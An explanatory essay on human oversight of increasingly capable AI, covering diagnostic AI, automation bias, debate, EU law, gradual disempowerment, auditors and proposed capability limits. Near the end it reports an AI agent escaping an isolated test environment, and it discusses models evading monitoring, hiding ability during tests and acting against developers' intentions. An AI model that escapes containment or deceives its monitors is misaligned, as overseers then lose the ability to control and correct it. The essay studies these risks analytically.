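People checking an AI system need to be sceptical at the right moments, and a better system makes that harder. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with high-quality AI looked at résumés less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with AI deliberately made less accurate.

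### Reviewing MAI-DxO

In many of these experiments, the AI was only somewhat better than the people, but the gap can be much wider. In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* between physicians and its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Like a doctor, the system asks about symptoms and orders tests before it makes a diagnosis.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the system's results on complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

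| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases, with textbooks and the internet | 83% | 36% |
| The same cases, without them | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study measures how much less accurate physicians are than MAI-DxO, but not how well they would review its diagnoses, because no physician reviewed them. If a physician with references could correct 36 percent of the system's wrong diagnoses in complex cases, its accuracy would rise by 6 percentage points. Overruling more than about 7 percent of its correct diagnoses would erase that gain. Physicians working alone missed the right diagnosis in 64 percent of the complex cases, so to be useful, a reviewer would have to accept many diagnoses that she would not have reached herself.

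A person may be able to check a system that is better at the task, because recognizing a good diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it. Once somebody suggests a rare disease, a physician can look up its symptoms and order a test for it. But a small trial by Goh and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues also describe, is discouraging. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

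The comparison probably exaggerates the gap a hospital would face. The cases were simulated, and the physicians were generalists working alone on unusual cases, whereas a hospital would call in specialists. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will next test the system on patients in emergency waiting rooms at a Boston hospital, where researchers plan to compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The test would measure the gap more realistically, but it would not show whether physicians can catch the system's mistakes.

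In another *Science* study from 2026, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests using such models for second opinions until trials have tested them on patients. The AI would then check the physician's diagnosis instead of the physician checking the AI's. The physician would still have to decide who was right when they disagreed.

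### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves people with the most difficult cases. Because the machine handles everything else, people get less practice at the skills those cases require. The rest of the time, they watch a machine that rarely fails, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

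An operator in a chemical plant might once have adjusted the temperature fifty times a day. Now a controller does it, and she steps in about once a month, when there is a problem the controller can't handle. She has lost the hundreds of easy adjustments that taught her how the plant behaved, and almost all her practice now comes in emergencies. A more reliable controller would make her interventions rarer and leave her even less prepared for each one.

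Aviation provides some of the best evidence that automation can weaken the skills people need to check it. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on airline pilots found that automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next.

The most discussed evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas. The researchers compared procedures done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

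Critics gave several reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill:

- The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas to find.
- The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.
- The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, nor did the detection of advanced growths.

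The first objection is the most serious, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods. The third is weaker, since a study of this size can easily miss a real decline in a rarer outcome. The result is a reasonable warning but far from proof. Research on older tools is more reassuring. Reviews of more than a hundred classroom studies found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills, though students who use calculators still have to decide which calculation to do.

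Loss of skill matters much less for routine review than when the system breaks down and the reviewer has to do the work herself. If the reviewer in the first table lost a fifth of her ability to fix errors, c would fall from 0.40 to 0.32. She would stop being useful once the system was right 86 percent of the time, instead of 89 percent. A system that is improving quickly would soon pass both levels.

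### How closely people check agents

AI agents can also take more actions than a person has time to check. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour, such as opening files and running commands, and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Checking an hour of the agent's work would take an hour and a quarter. Someone who runs several agents has to check a sample of the actions or only the final result.

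Evidence on how people handle this is indirect. In the coding sessions that Anthropic studied, users left most decisions about how to do the work to Claude. A broader Anthropic index, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, classifies 52 percent of tasks as Claude assisting a person, up from 47 percent in 2025. So people do not seem to be withdrawing from the work altogether. But these figures show who directs the work, and someone who directs an agent closely may still read very few of its individual actions.

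A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues addresses checking more directly, although it covers generative AI in general. They asked 319 office workers and other professionals about 936 occasions on which they had used it. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. This could be sensible, since a system that is usually right needs less checking. It becomes dangerous if confidence grows faster than accuracy, or if the system is reliable at most tasks but bad at a few that look similar.

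### When checking is easier than doing

A reviewer doesn't have to be better than the system if checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 is correct takes only a few seconds, and a child could check a mathematician's answer this way.

The best recent example is also from mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP that month. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The better-known determinant subtracts the same products instead of adding them, giving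 4 − 6 = −2.

On large grids, that small difference greatly changes how much computation is needed. Efficient methods exist for computing the determinant, but the new proofs show that none exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

People had failed to prove this for more than forty years, but they don't have to match the AI to check its work. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which software can check that each step follows from the ones before. The software rejects a proof with a wrong step, even if it would convince a reader. So c is close to 1 for errors in the reasoning, whether or not anyone involved could have found the proof.

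Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose someone had defined the problem so that the number of operations had to stay the same for grids of every size. Computing the permanent obviously takes more operations for a large grid than for a small one, so the theorem would be true but trivial, and Lean would accept it. So people have to read the definitions and confirm that they describe the real problem. This is much less work than reading the proof, because the definitions are short and experts agreed on them long ago.

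Few other jobs divide so neatly. Nobody can write a formal definition of good advice about whether the building firm should bid for a bigger contract. Where a check exists, it may cover only part of the work. A program can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted, because the tests left something out. The bookkeeper can confirm in minutes that the accounts match the bank statement, but not that the AI has chosen the right bills to delay.

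Omissions are especially hard to check. If AI summarizes 300 documents, a reviewer can compare each sentence of the summary with its source, but she may have to read all 300 to find out whether the summary omits something important. Similarly, if a radiology report describes one abnormality correctly and doesn't mention another, a reviewer may have to examine the whole scan to find the one it missed.

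*Nothing to Check*, an essay about venture capital, argues that people stay useful as long as they can spell out and check the machine's reasoning. By that standard, investors risk losing their usefulness, because they choose companies largely by intuition. But the essay overstates the importance of explanation. A person can see that a Go program wins its games without understanding why it made each move. Investors' choices are hard to check because it can take years to find out whether a company succeeds.

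### Using AI to judge AI

If checking is too hard for a person alone, another AI system might help. Margondai and colleagues review several experiments on this. In the best-known method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, chooses between them. The hope is that the judge can spot a flaw in an argument more easily after an opponent has pointed it out.

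In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent. The debaters had information that the judges lacked and could share it. Kenton and colleagues tested debate the same year on problems where the debaters had no extra information, and the gains shrank or disappeared. Debate therefore seems to help more when judges lack facts than when they can't follow the argument, and a person reviewing a much stronger system may have both problems.

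Even a judge who is right 88 percent of the time may not improve on the system she checks. On a question with two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so if she is equally accurate whichever answer the system gave, her c is 0.88 and her v is 0.12. The formula then gives a final accuracy of 88 percent, whatever the system's own accuracy. She improves a system that is right 75 percent of the time, but she makes one that is right 95 percent of the time less accurate unless she overrules it only when she is especially sure.

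Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments, with the weaker model standing in for a person supervising a system that is better at the task than she is. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that this brought out much of the strong model's ability, but not all of it.

Software can also show reviewers where to look. Kulveit and colleagues describe Docent, a 2025 tool that helps people search the enormous logs that agents produce for signs of odd reasoning or behaviour. Reviewers then have less to read because they can concentrate on the suspicious parts. But if they do, the share of errors they catch, c, can't exceed the share that the tool brings to their attention.

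Vaccaro and colleagues used AI to help check AI in their October 2026 update. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers in full and extracted the numbers. Another agent, built on a model from a different family, then audited random samples of their work and mostly agreed with it. The researchers note that this agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since different models may make the same mistakes.

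Shared mistakes can undo much of the benefit of having a second agent check the first. Suppose the first agent gets 10 percent of its entries wrong. If the second catches 80 percent of those errors, 2 percent of the entries remain wrong. But if the second agent can't detect half of the errors and catches 80 percent of the rest, 6 percent remain wrong, and the two agents will agree on all of them.

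The researchers also checked a sample of 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they call a sanity check. If they had found no mistakes in 30 papers, they could have been reasonably confident only that the error rate was below about 10 percent. To show that it was below 1 percent, they would have needed to check about 300 papers at each stage and find no mistakes.

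## Keeping decisions with people

Even if a system is more accurate than any reviewer, there may be other reasons to have people make or approve its decisions. Suppose a city uses AI to allocate social housing. A housing officer checks the results for errors, such as a misread payslip. The city council decides whether families with children should come before people who have waited longest. When the city refuses someone a flat, somebody has to explain the decision, hear any appeal and face the consequences if the decision was wrong.

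People's skill relative to the system matters only for catching errors. If the officer introduces more errors than she fixes, her review does harm. But the council can decide who should come first even if the AI is better at ranking applicants, just as a customer can order a meal without being able to cook it. And government ministers routinely answer for departments whose staff know more about the work than they do.

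People need information, time and the power to refuse in order to decide what is wanted or answer for the outcome. An officer who approves 200 allocations in a 400-minute working day has two minutes for each. If she sees only the final ranking, she can't tell which rule put one family below another. If she also needs her manager's permission to change the ranking, she will seldom try, so she will make almost none of the decisions she signs.

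AI companies often promise to keep "humans in the loop" without saying which of these purposes they mean. According to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, the phrase can mean people giving AI its instructions, taking over at key moments, or reviewing the finished work. OpenAI's Operator agent, for example, handed control back to the user to enter payment details. The user was no better than the agent at typing a card number, but the money was theirs. Axios also points out that the phrase implies people make better decisions than AI, which isn't always true. That is a much more serious problem when people are reviewing work for errors than when they are spending their own money.

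### Who should settle questions of value

IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, argues that people should make value choices. Schneier distinguishes decisions based on facts from those based on judgments about what is right or wanted. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so patients should want whichever tool is more accurate. He expects human-machine teams to be best at many such tasks for a while, as they were in chess, and then AI alone.

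In Schneier's view, immigration policy has no single right answer, and no fact can settle a conflict between one neighbour's right to play music and another's right to quiet. He suggests that people could work out the rules and let machines apply them, sending the hard cases back to people.

The line between facts and values is less clear in practice. A scan may show a 30 percent chance of cancer, but whether to operate depends on how the patient weighs an unnecessary operation against a missed tumour. A reader of Schneier's blog gave the example of driverless cars, which might kill fewer people than human drivers do. A society could still find those deaths less acceptable, so the decision to allow the cars depends on more than their safety record.

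A more serious objection is that AI can also do much of the work of choosing values. It can advise the council on housing policy, and the council may come to rely on the advice. It can predict which policy residents would prefer, perhaps better than the councillors can. Another of Schneier's readers argued that once a society has decided how to combine its members' values, there probably is a best answer, and AI might find it more easily than people would. The same reader doubted that people are good at such questions, since their answers can depend on whether they have eaten.

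AI can also settle a choice without anyone asking it to. Suppose the council votes to give priority to "urgent need" and leaves the details to the software. The software then ranks overcrowded flats against damp ones thousands of times, and those rankings become the policy. Schneier's arrangement doesn't prevent this, because the system that sends back the hard cases also classifies which cases are hard.

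The usual reply is that authority does not rest on skill. A court's ruling binds the parties because the law gives the judge the power to decide, even if a lawyer knows the subject better. A pollster who could predict an election perfectly would still have no right to cancel it. If people kept value choices only because they were better at them, they would have to give them up once machines became better. One commenter reminded Schneier that people once thought machines would not reach grandmaster level at chess.

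This reply is convincing about who is entitled to decide, but that entitlement doesn't ensure that the decision has any effect. A council that never looks at how the software interprets "urgent need" loses control of the policy, even though it still has authority over it. To keep control, the council would have to see a range of real cases, including ones that were easy for the software, and be able to change the rule.

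### Blame without control

Keeping a person to answer for the outcome can also mean blaming someone who could barely control the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes such cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

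One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many early accounts blamed the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to take over in a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but after years of automation they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

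A later case shows that the person may deserve some of the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and also that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving and had done too little to make sure drivers paid attention. Her job was to watch a machine that rarely required her to act, which people do badly.

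The officer who has two minutes for each allocation is in a similar position. The city could point to her signature if a decision turned out to be illegal, although it had set the pace and bought the software. A person can fairly answer for an outcome only if she could have changed it. If nobody at her level could, responsibility belongs with whoever chose the system and the workload.

### What European law requires

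Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. According to the article, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
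- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

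These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

On paper, the Act gives an overseer most of what she needs, including information and the power to reject the system's output, though it sets no minimum time for each decision. But a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still be swayed by it, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that human review improves the decisions.

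Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks this is a general weakness of such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies help governments justify using faulty algorithms, and help officials and vendors avoid responsibility for the results, because they make it look as if someone is in control.

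Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The city, for instance, could test its officers with planted errors before relying on them to catch real ones. This is a better test of oversight than checking whether a person signed the form. But it works best for catching errors, since no experiment can show whether families or long-waiting applicants should come first.

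### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves raise all of these issues. A person might notice that a supposed tank is a school bus, decide whether an attack is worth the risk to civilians, and stand trial if the attack was a crime. There may also be very little time. Axios quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that nobody argues AI should decide to launch nuclear weapons, and nobody objects to using it to shoot down incoming missiles. He was unsure about cases in between, such as an approaching bomber that leaves no time to consult a person.

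Governments have only just agreed to start writing rules for such weapons. On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons decided to spend the next two years working on an international instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the work to separate weapons that international humanitarian law forbids from those that countries may use under restrictions.

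The countries did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. Most wanted it to be, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant. The conference could act only by consensus. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate," so the text uses "elaborate." Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down" and said armies were already using AI to help choose targets. The decision therefore creates a process but leaves armies free, for now, to decide how much control a person keeps.

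### The cost of waiting for a person

An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and companies face a milder version of the same pressure. ashbhatia's *The Shifting Bottleneck* argues that keeping a human in the loop was always temporary, because people slow a process down and firms try to remove whatever slows them down. Once code review becomes the bottleneck, for example, the firm automates that too.

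A simple calculation shows why the pressure grows as AI improves. Suppose a review takes half an hour, costs $20 and catches 40 percent of errors, and the reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

| System's time per decision | System's error rate | Total time with review | Review cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 20% | 1.05 times as long | $250 |
| 1 hour | 5% | 1.5 times as long | $1,000 |
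| 1 minute | 1% | 31 times as long | $5,000 |

If each error costs the firm $2,000, review pays for itself until the error rate falls below 2.5 percent. Below that rate, the firm saves money by dropping review, and a competitor that has already dropped it can charge less and respond faster.

Dropping the review may be the right decision, but the firm's costs are a poor guide if other people bear most of the harm. If each error also costs customers $10,000, review is worthwhile, counting both the firm's and customers' costs, until the error rate falls to about 0.4 percent. Between 0.4 and 2.5 percent, the firm would drop a check that its customers need. It would keep the check if it had to pay for their losses.

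Even then, the calculation covers only errors. The officer who checks housing allocations may also hear appeals and tell the council when its policy is hurting people. If the city removes her because she no longer catches enough errors, it also loses those functions unless it gives them to someone else.

ashbhatia would keep people at both ends of the process, where they specify what is wanted and check whether they got it. But he says only that the checking can't be delegated "just yet," and he expects people to keep moving up until AI takes over those levels too, or until a decision is so serious that a person has to be liable for it. This is the move-up argument with an end date. It leaves law, more than skill, to keep people in the process.

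### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that if many organizations remove people for good local reasons, the combined effect could be much larger than any of them intended. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out their orders. People can put pressure on these institutions by voting or by shopping elsewhere, but also by striking, refusing to cooperate or leaving.

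AI that does the work weakens that pressure, even if no system seizes power. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated. Some states that depend on oil revenue already have this problem. Losses in one area can then spread to others, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Each step could look sensible, and the result might be very hard to reverse.

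Critics object that people would have capable AI too. AI systems that did what their owners wanted could warn people about the danger and help them organize against it. Retired people, who do no paid work, still own property, vote and have a great deal of political influence. On this view, the argument is really about a more familiar problem, such as AI systems that don't follow instructions or a few people who own too much.

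The objection about loyal AI is good, but it assumes that most people have access to AI as capable as what companies and governments use. Warnings also don't remove the reason to compete. A firm could learn of the long-term danger from its AI adviser and still expect to lose customers next month if it keeps its human reviewers. Retired people are a weaker counterexample, because they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen what happens to political rights when a state needs hardly anyone's labour, so the argument is a plausible warning with little direct evidence.

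### What the remedies require of people

The proposals for keeping people in control differ most in what people would have to do.

| Remedy | What people have to do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | Make certain decisions themselves, with time to study each | Works only for a small number of decisions |
| Sampled audits | Examine a random selection of decisions closely | Finds errors after they have done harm |
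| Outside auditors | Understand a company's systems and see its evidence | Depends on access and on someone acting on the findings |
| Paid practice | Regularly do some of the work without AI | Doesn't help people keep up with a system that keeps improving |
| Limits on capability | Agree on a limit and measure when AI reaches it | Fails if an important developer refuses |

Reserving a decision for people makes most sense when the decision is rare, serious and partly about values, such as setting a housing policy or starting a war. The law can make such a decision invalid unless a person makes it. Reserving routine decisions for people leaves much more of AI's capability unused, and it would probably return the officer to two minutes per case.

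Sampling uses the officer's time better. Instead of reviewing 200 allocations for two minutes each, she could study 10 random ones for 40 minutes each, interview the applicants and check how the software had interpreted the council's rule. This doesn't delay the other 190 decisions, and the number of cases she needs to study barely grows if the city allocates ten times as many flats. So sampling is easier to defend against competitive pressure than reviewing everything. But it is no use against errors so serious that even one is unacceptable.

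The same job could include paid practice, with the officer deciding a few cases each week before seeing the AI's answer. She would lose less of her skill, and the city could compare her decisions with the software's. The city would have to pay for this time even when the AI could do the same work for less money. The expense is easiest to justify for work she may have to take over when the system fails.

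### Outside auditors at AI companies

The officer can audit the software's decisions but not the company that built it. That takes outside auditors, who need the right to tell readers when evidence has been withheld. METR had this right when it assessed AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, but METR could disclose this and say whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if the company controlled the whole report.

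Even with full access, auditors may not be able to settle the question. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Several independent teams are better than one, but none could stop the company from releasing a model unless a contract or law gave them that power.

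### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

The other remedies try to help people cope with whatever AI companies build. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI can exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to preserve people's agency while still building smarter systems. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

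Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They want shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

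The proposal lacks most of what it would need to work. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Its only guidance is that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since critics can hold a company to a condition it has publicly accepted, but nothing enforces the condition yet.

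OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the next chunk of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A fall in perplexity from 10 to 8 is a fall in loss from 2.30 to 2.08. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

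Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can't show directly how far AI has passed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time predicted the next chunk of text better than people did, although people were better at almost everything else. Someone would have to decide which level of perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures. He agrees with the aim, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight," but sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

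Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is the stage that loss measures. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at tasks such as writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

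Companies could also cheat easily by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

Finally, a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, so progress would jump when the limit loosened.

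Kaplan's objections apply more to the proposed measurement than to the idea of a limit, and Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wants to track three more: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people need to know to stay in control. They are also harder to verify from outside than a loss figure, and a model good at evading monitoring might hide some of its ability during the test. A limit based on them would need auditors with inside access to every leading company, and someone with the authority to make a company stop.
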